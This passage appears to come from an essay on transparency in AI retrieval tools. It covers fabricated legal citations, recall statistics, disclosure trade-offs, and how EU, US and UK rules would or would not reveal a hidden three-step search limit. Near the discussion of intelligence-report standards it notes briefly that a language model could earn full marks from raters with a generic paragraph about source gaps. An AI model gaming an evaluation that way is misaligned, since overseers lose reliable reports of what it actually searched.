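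Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell during the year:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
| July to September | 376 |
| October to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools. He told Robert that he didn't think there were that many cases, "all things considered". Lawyers' use of AI was growing over the same period, so the rate per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen faster than the count. The last figure may still rise, because recent decisions can take time to find.

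The true number is higher than any of these counts because people miss many of the errors, judges don't mention all those they spot, and most decisions come from state trial courts, which don't publish them where researchers can easily find them (The Volokh Conspiracy, *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI*, 2026). The problem grew quickly in Canada, where Law360 Canada (2026) found seven decisions that flagged non-existent cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

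These totals don't measure how often lawyers make the mistake, because most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Opacity also can't explain all of the cases. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it through. The judge found seven quotations that either weren't in the decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

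That lawyer already knew that the draft contained errors, and he could have looked up every quotation. He would not have read a panel describing the search either. A panel stating plainly that no search took place might have helped someone who didn't realise that a chatbot can write a citation without searching for it.

The database also can't count real decisions that a search missed, even one that would have won the argument. If better models invent fewer cases, this more obvious error will become rarer, but omissions will remain just as hard to count.

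### Would proven accuracy be enough?

If people will use an opaque system anyway, testing it thoroughly might do more good than requiring it to provide explanations. The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), concluding that careful testing of a medical AI's accuracy in a defined use should matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. Medicine has also adopted treatments because of persuasive theories about how they worked, and trials later showed that they didn't help.

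In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin recommends that important decisions use models people can understand directly, rather than opaque models with explanations added. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. She also disputes the common belief that understandable models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a short list of rules using age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula used in American courts.

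Rudin's argument is strongest for data that already come in meaningful columns, such as a person's age or number of convictions. It is harder to apply to free text, where interpretable document rankers have sometimes performed worse than neural ones. But a retrieval system can combine interpretable and opaque parts. A hospital could use exact, readable rules to decide which databases and dates the search covers, and a neural network to rank the matching papers. A pharmacist who read every match would not need to understand how the network ranked them.

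London's argument is better suited to systems whose failures become visible. A patient who takes aspirin can usually tell whether the headache has gone, but a pharmacist whose search misses a trial gets no such signal, so testing has to reveal these failures before the system is used. This is harder because many tests use questions unlike those doctors ask. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) complain in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that most evaluations use hypothetical or exam-style questions. They built a blinded evaluation from 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence.

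Even a realistic test produces an average, which can hide how the system performed on the searches that matter. For example, a system that reads only English titles and abstracts might be tested on 1,000 questions, each with exactly one relevant trial.

| Language of the trial | Questions | Trials found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 950 | 922 | 97% |
| Other languages | 50 | 28 | 56% |
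| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise an average recall of 95%, but that figure would badly mislead a pharmacist looking for a trial of a drug used mainly in Japan. If the supplier also disclosed that the system "searches English titles and abstracts only", the pharmacist would know that the average may not apply to their search.

Measured recall does help with a negative answer when it applies to the question. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that a relevant trial exists, and let *r* be the recall for this kind of question. If a search finds nothing, the chance that a trial exists anyway is:

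p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

The top line is the chance that a trial exists and the search misses it, and the bottom line adds the chance that no trial exists.

| Recall | If the chance was 50% before | If the chance was 5% before |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 56% | 31% | 2% |

If the pharmacist initially thought a trial was as likely as not to exist, finding nothing makes its existence unlikely when recall is 97%, but leaves almost a one-in-three chance when recall is 56%. The pharmacist can use the formula to work out how far to trust an empty result, though not whether this particular search missed a trial. To do this, they need to know which recall figure to use, and for that they need to know the system's constraints.

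People who prioritize accuracy and people who prioritize transparency disagree less than they seem to, because London wants systems tested for a defined use, and defining a use includes stating its limits. A medicine's label can warn that the drug hasn't been tested in pregnant women without explaining how it works. Similarly, a retrieval system's label could give separate recall figures for the kinds of question it handles well and badly.

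A label would also need a date, because a product can change after it is tested. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, found that the company's continual updates limit comparisons between tests done at different times. The review describes the evidence as thin for a product that so many clinicians use. It also found that OpenEvidence often reinforced clinical decisions instead of changing them, which could mean that the doctors were already right or that the system made them more confident in their first judgment.

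Other tests have raised doubts. Exame describes a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which three general-purpose models did better than OpenEvidence and a rival medical product. The study used 500 questions on medical knowledge, 500 items on agreement with clinical criteria, and 100 real questions from physicians. A letter in the same journal in September questioned whether such limited tests could support such broad conclusions. Anyone who relies on accuracy instead of transparency has to decide which of these tests to believe and work out whether the product has changed since they were run.

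### A double standard for machines?

People can't fully explain their decisions either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics of AI often hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than people. A bank employee may decide on a loan partly from a first impression of the applicant's clothes and then sincerely give a more respectable reason. Courts and public bodies accept the reasons people give without examining their brains.

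Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation and object only to demands for a system's inner workings, such as the weights in a neural network. They prefer the kind of explanation people give one another, which refers to what someone believed and was trying to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance.

A search can easily be described by its goal and constraints. "I looked for the shortest path, up to three steps" gives both without mentioning network weights, much as a colleague might say "I checked the custody records but not the vehicle database." The double-standard argument therefore counts against some technical explanations of rankings, but hardly at all against showing users a system's goals and constraints.

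Some professions required people to document their searches long before language models existed. A medical reviewer who follows the PRISMA-S checklist has to report every database, filter and date, and can't just say that experienced people searched carefully. Expecting the same information from software holds it to the same standard. The complaint that software faces a double standard is stronger for one doctor's everyday searches, which nobody asks the doctor to document.

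People can be wrong about what they searched. A tired analyst may sincerely claim to have checked a database that they forgot to check. Software has an advantage here because it can keep a log of what it did. It may even be fair to require more detail from software than from a person, since software can provide it much more easily.

### What disclosure can cost

Organisations sometimes have good reasons to keep details of a search private. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) includes among these protecting intellectual property and stopping people from manipulating a system that analyses them. Protecting sources is another reason in police and intelligence work.

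Suppose a restricted database holds an informant's report on Person B. An analyst without access searches for B and sees "1 record withheld". The message is accurate and useful, but it also reveals that somebody has been talking to the police about B. If that information reached B's associates, the informant could be in danger. The leak occurs because the message appears only when a record exists. With a fixed line under every answer, such as "This search never includes restricted intelligence", the analyst learns about the restriction but not whether it affected this result. The analyst can then ask someone with access to run the search.

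Knowing a limit could also help the people under investigation. A gang that learned that the police software stops at three steps might add another go-between. That is a reason not to publish the limit, but analysts still need to know it so they can tell when to search further. Keeping it secret is harder in court, where a defendant may have good grounds for asking how the police searched. The police could vary or extend the search in later cases so that information disclosed in court no longer helps people evade it.

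The risk of manipulated rankings depends on who can change the documents. One method described earlier explains a ranking by finding words that would have raised a document's position. A librarian could use it to understand why a trial ranked low, and a drug company could use it to raise the position of its own web page. The company has much less opportunity to change documents in a closed collection of published papers, and a suspect normally has no opportunity to change those in a police database. Disclosing ranking rules is therefore riskier for web search than for most systems in this field. Telling users that an index ends in September carries almost no risk of manipulation.

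Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. A supplier may have spent years on a ranking formula that a rival could copy from published code. The list of databases, the latest date in the index and the maximum length of a search are less valuable, and a competitor could often discover them by running a few tests. A hospital or police force can also ask for these details before it buys, when it has the most bargaining power. Zerilli and colleagues note that public bodies often acquire AI through ordinary purchases that need no ministerial approval, and that little is known about how well they can buy such systems.

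A demanding rule can lead a supplier to leave a market, which leaves clinicians without the product, and some of them may turn to a general chatbot instead. Avvenire reports that OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom this year and cited the EU's AI Act. The report doesn't show that transparency was the obstacle, and the Act isn't British law, so the company may have had other reasons.

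Much of this conflict eases once an organisation decides who needs the information. Hayes and colleagues' definition of transparency requires information to be available, understandable and sufficient for a particular audience to do a particular thing. An analyst needs enough information to interpret an empty result, usually a few lines about coverage and limits. An auditor may need the ranking rules and the logs, under a duty of confidentiality. The public may need to know that the police use the system, and for what. A good reason to withhold information from one of these groups doesn't automatically justify withholding it from the others.

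## What do laws and professional rules require?

The EU's AI Act, the American rules on medical software and intelligence reports, and the professional rules for lawyers all cover what people need to know about an AI system or their work with it. None expressly requires a search tool to state, beside each answer, where the search stopped. Some would require the supplier to disclose a limit in a manual, and others expect the user to find it.

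### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the company that supplies a system is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. If a police force buys a search tool, the force is the deployer, and most of the information the Act requires goes to the force rather than to its analysts.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The provider must state the system's intended purpose, tested accuracy and limitations, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. Where relevant, the instructions must also cover any ability the system has to explain its output or keep logs.

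The intended purpose is a goal, though a very general one, such as finding connections in crime records. A three-step limit on a search is a constraint, and a complete account of the system's limitations would probably have to include it. Suppose a provider tests its tool on 500 pairs of people, each pair linked within three steps. The tool finds 495 of the links, so the provider reports 99% accuracy. If half the linked pairs that analysts ask about are more than three steps apart, the tool will find only about half of the links. The provider knows that distance affects accuracy, so Article 13 requires it to disclose that effect along with the 99% figure.

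But the instructions describe the system in general. An analyst may learn from them that one kind of search stops at three steps and another finds only direct ties, but not which kind a particular question triggered.

Article 14 is more relevant to the analyst because it concerns the people who oversee the system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limitations, interpret its output and decide when to disregard it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article mentions this risk particularly for systems that give people information for their decisions, as a search tool does.

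However, the overseer may be a supervisor who never queries the system, and a provider might try to meet the duty with a training course. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police. The technical documentation that could help an outsider check the provider's statements goes to the authorities and the bodies that assess compliance, not to analysts.

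Article 86 gives people outside the organisation the right to ask for an explanation of a decision that affects them, if the deployer based it on a high-risk system's output. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits this right to decisions that have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can also make exceptions.

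An explanation of a result, given after the decision, need not cover what the search left out. It is also more useful for false matches than for missed links. A man arrested because of a false match can ask about the decision to arrest him, but a kidnapping victim whom police fail to find because of a missed link probably has no decision to ask about.

### Are search tools high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Those for law enforcement are assessing someone's risk of offending or of becoming a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during an investigation. The list doesn't include searching crime records.

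The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explicitly states that the law-enforcement entries do not cover tools for working with information, as opposed to evaluating its reliability. Among these tools it lists search "in its various forms", including knowledge-graph search, the kind of network search that Pan runs.

The draft is not binding, and a court could read the Act differently. The European Commission also missed the deadline of 2 February 2026 for this guidance, which is given in its *Article 6*. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

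A search tool that falls within Annex III may still be exempt under Article 6(3), which covers systems that pose no significant risk, including those that don't materially influence a decision. One way to qualify is to perform only a preparatory task, and the Act's recitals give indexing, searching, processing and linking as examples. The European Commission says the exemption is narrow and that the output must be a general input to someone's assessment, such as references to the relevant law, not a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case.

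It is unclear whether replying "No link found" counts as a preparatory task. The provider can argue that the software only reports what is in the records and leaves the evaluation to the analyst. But the recitals also require a preparatory task's possible impact on the later assessment to be "very low", and an analyst may drop Person B from an inquiry because of this one reply. The provider probably has the stronger argument, since the recitals explicitly mention searching. Still, treating search as only preparation overlooks that it also determines what the analyst does not see.

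Another example in the draft addresses this danger. Software that sorts visa documents into folders can qualify for a separate exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but not if it hides documents or ranks them in a way that evaluates them. A provider whose search tool ranks or filters records could avoid this restriction by relying on the preparatory exemption instead.

Providers decide whether their system is exempt from the high-risk duties. They must document the assessment, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. Nobody has to tell the analyst that the system is exempt, or why.

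The Commission's draft does close some obvious loopholes. A provider can't avoid the duties just by requiring a person to review the output. It also can't split a product into a search component and a component that recommends suspects, then claim the exemption for the search component. The draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as a single system, and applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

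### How profiling brings the duties back

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. Predicting who is likely to have committed an offence is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be.

A police tool that profiles people cannot use the exemption, and profiling during an investigation is itself one of the uses listed in Annex III. The table applies the Commission's draft to some invented requests. Its examples of police systems also appear in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*.

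| Request | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Is there a link between Person A and Person B?" | Search, so outside Annex III |
| "Which recent burglaries used the same method?" | Pattern detection, so outside Annex III |
| "Which people in our records fit this witness's description and could be suspects?" | Profiling, so high-risk |
| "Judging by their past behaviour, which of these people probably used this phone?" | Probably profiling, so high-risk |

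The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, based on the purposes it intends the system to serve. A product that handled all four requests would probably be high-risk as a whole, so its instructions would have to disclose the three-step limit on links. If the provider then removed the two profiling features, it would no longer have to disclose the limit, even though the limit would remain.

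This makes more sense if the main aim is to protect people from false suspicion than if it is to help analysts avoid mistakes, because profiling is more likely than a missed link to cause false suspicion. But the Commission also considers omissions. When discussing tools that assess the risk to possible victims, it warns that a false negative could lead the police to withhold protection.

### Judges and intelligence agencies

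Annex III also covers systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. Here too the European Commission generally leaves out search tools, such as an ordinary search engine that finds case law by keyword. A system that takes the facts of a case from the judge and suggests precedents and how they apply is high-risk. One that summarises the law it retrieves, or resolves an ambiguity in it, probably is too.

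The line between retrieving and interpreting is less clear than this suggests, because a system like Pan has to interpret the question before it retrieves anything. The Commission is referring to interpretation of the legal sources, but misreading the question can also cause a judge to miss the most important case.

A system that analyses the facts of a case can be high-risk if it is intended for judges, but this entry does not cover systems intended for the parties and their lawyers, even if they analyse the facts in exactly the same way.

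The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion doesn't cover systems that an intelligence agency uses to investigate crimes. If a provider sells the same high-risk system to the police and an intelligence agency, the system must meet the high-risk requirements, but the agency doesn't have a deployer's duties when it uses the system for national security. Its analysts might still benefit from the instructions that the provider had to write for the police.

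### When the EU duties start

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 6(3), 13, 14 and 86. Its additions to Article 6 concern the safety components of products, not search tools.

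| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13 and 14, for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. For public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030. A police force that buys a high-risk tool in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years after the main deadline before the provider has to supply Article 13 instructions.

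It is less clear when people can use the right to an explanation in Article 86. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a copy of the text that predates the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to be in force. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

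Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the level of risk. The Act originally required them to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate, but the European Parliament and Council weakened this duty in 2026. A good training course would teach analysts to ask where a search stops, but it can't give them the answer if the provider has never disclosed it.

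### Medical software in the United States

In the United States, transparency is one of the conditions that let software for clinical decisions avoid regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, and its recommendations must be for health professionals. It must also let those professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software. Software that doesn't meet these conditions is still legal, but it may have to follow the rules for medical devices.

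The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the test in nonbinding guidance, revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, the patients it is for, the data it needs, how its algorithm works and the evidence behind it, and recommends telling clinicians about missing or unexpected data. One of the 2026 changes made the policy more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

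Suppose a system advises a pharmacist to lower a patient's warfarin dose and cites three trials. The pharmacist can read the trials and decide whether they justify the advice, which helps satisfy the test. If the search missed a fourth trial, that trial isn't part of the basis for the recommendation. The FDA's advice to describe how the software works might lead a maker to disclose that the index ends in March. But the agency's examples of missing data involve patient information, such as an absent test result, rather than gaps in the literature.

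The test also depends on what the software enables clinicians to do, whether or not they do it. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a source. A product could still meet this part of the test if its users ignored the links it offered, although the FDA considers automation bias a risk.

### Standards for intelligence reports

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets binding standards for what analysts in US intelligence agencies tell the readers of their reports. It does not cover the information that software suppliers give analysts.

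The 2015 version requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must explain the uncertainty in their main judgments and what causes it, including gaps in their knowledge. They must also distinguish evidence from assumptions, and state an assumption explicitly if it supports a central part of the argument or fills an important gap in their knowledge.

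An analyst who writes "A and B have no link" after a three-step search is reporting an assumption as a finding. A better report would state that a search of crime records up to three steps found no link, and that a longer chain remains possible. The analyst can write that only if they know the search's limit. The directive gives them a good reason to ask the supplier about it, but doesn't oblige the supplier to answer.

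The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. "Likely", for example, means a probability of 55–80%, while confidence is how well founded the judgment is. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An American analyst might therefore misread Pan's old confidence score of 0.92 much as the British analysts did.

Testing language models against these standards is hard because even human experts apply them inconsistently. In *Better Together* (Marcoci et al., 2019), 15 people used the directive's criteria to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable despite training, but averages across several raters were much more reliable, and the paper recommends using at least three. A single score for a model's report, whether from a person or another model, is therefore weak evidence of whether the report meets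 the standards.

Raters also need the search log, because only the log would show whether the gaps described in a report are the real ones. Without it, a language model could earn full marks for a generic paragraph about gaps in its sources.

### Rules for lawyers

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal civil case certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The rule is binding and applies whether or not the lawyer used AI. Some judges have also issued their own orders, which may require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they checked its output.

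The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory, tells lawyers to understand the capabilities and limits of the AI tools they use, and says that how much checking is necessary depends on the tool and the task. In *Ayinde* (2025), a ruling on fabricated citations, England's High Court warned that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources.

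These rules work better for catching errors in the text than omissions from it. Suppose a research tool's index ends in March, and the state's highest court rules in June on the question a lawyer is researching. The lawyer can open every case the tool cites, confirm that each one is real and accurately quoted, and still miss the June ruling.

The duty to tell a court about unfavourable cases wouldn't necessarily help, because this lawyer doesn't know of the June ruling. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which states adopt in their own versions, requires lawyers to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction only if they know of it and the other side hasn't mentioned it. The duties of competence and reasonable inquiry are more useful here because they give the lawyer a reason to check how current the index is and to search again elsewhere. But the lawyer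 still has to discover the constraint, and none of these rules apply to the tool's supplier.

### Public records in the United Kingdom

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard provides a form in which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. Each record covers why the body uses the tool, how it affects decisions, who oversees it, what data it uses and what risks it poses. Government policy, rather than a statute, makes the records mandatory for central departments and some other national bodies. The requirement applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. Other bodies, such as local police forces, can publish records voluntarily.

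A record can describe both a tool's goals and its technical limits, and anyone, including an analyst, can read it. But the writer may well describe the tool as "searching for links between people" without mentioning the number of steps. Public bodies can also withhold sensitive details for reasons such as national security. The record is for public accountability, and nobody has to add the constraints that applied to a particular search.

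### One hidden limit

Suppose a police force buys a tool like Pan but without the panel, and the supplier has told nobody about the three-step limit. An analyst searches for a link between Person A and Person B, who are four steps apart, and reads "No link found."

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act probably won't help a police force in the EU, because the Commission's draft puts this kind of search outside Annex III. If the tool also profiles suspects, those articles should eventually require the instructions to state the limit and the design to help the people overseeing the tool understand it. Even then, the analyst might not see the limit when the answer appears. A British force could publish a transparency record, but it doesn't have to, and the record might not be detailed enough to include the limit.

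An American intelligence analyst using the same tool would have to describe their method to the report's readers, and might discover the limit while trying to. A lawyer's duty to check legal research wouldn't cover the police search. Neither would the medical test or PRISMA-S, which calls only on medical reviewers to report the limits of each search.

The force could still ask about limits before it buys, or test the tool itself. The table compares what the rules would do.

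| Rule | Who must inform whom, and when | What it reaches | Status | Would the analyst learn of the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider informs deployer, with the system | General goals and constraints, and test results | Binding from December 2027 for Annex III uses | If the tool is high-risk and the force passes on the instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider enables overseers to understand the system, during use | Results and constraints | Same | If the tool is high-risk and the analyst is an overseer |
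| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer informs the affected person, after a decision and on request | Results | Apparently in force, but probably unusable until December 2027 | No |
| AI Act, literacy duty | Provider and deployer support their own staff's knowledge of AI | General knowledge of AI | Binding now | Only if the training covers it |
| US clinical software test | Software maker enables clinician to review the basis of a recommendation, at the time of use | Results | Statute in force, as a condition for avoiding device rules | Doesn't apply to police |
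| FDA guidance on that test | Software maker informs clinician, in the software or its labelling | Results, goals and some constraints | Guidance | Doesn't apply to police |
| Directive 203 | Analyst informs readers, in the report | Results, constraints and assumptions | Binding on US intelligence agencies | Only by finding out for themselves |
| Rule 11 | Lawyer certifies arguments to the court, on filing | Verification of results | Binding in US federal civil cases | Doesn't apply to police searches |
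| Formal Opinion 512 | Lawyer learns the tool's limits and checks its output, before relying on it | Constraints and verification of results | Guidance | Doesn't apply to police searches |
| UK transparency records | Public body informs the public, in a published record | General goals and some constraints | Mandatory by policy for central government, voluntary for local police | Only if the record mentions it |
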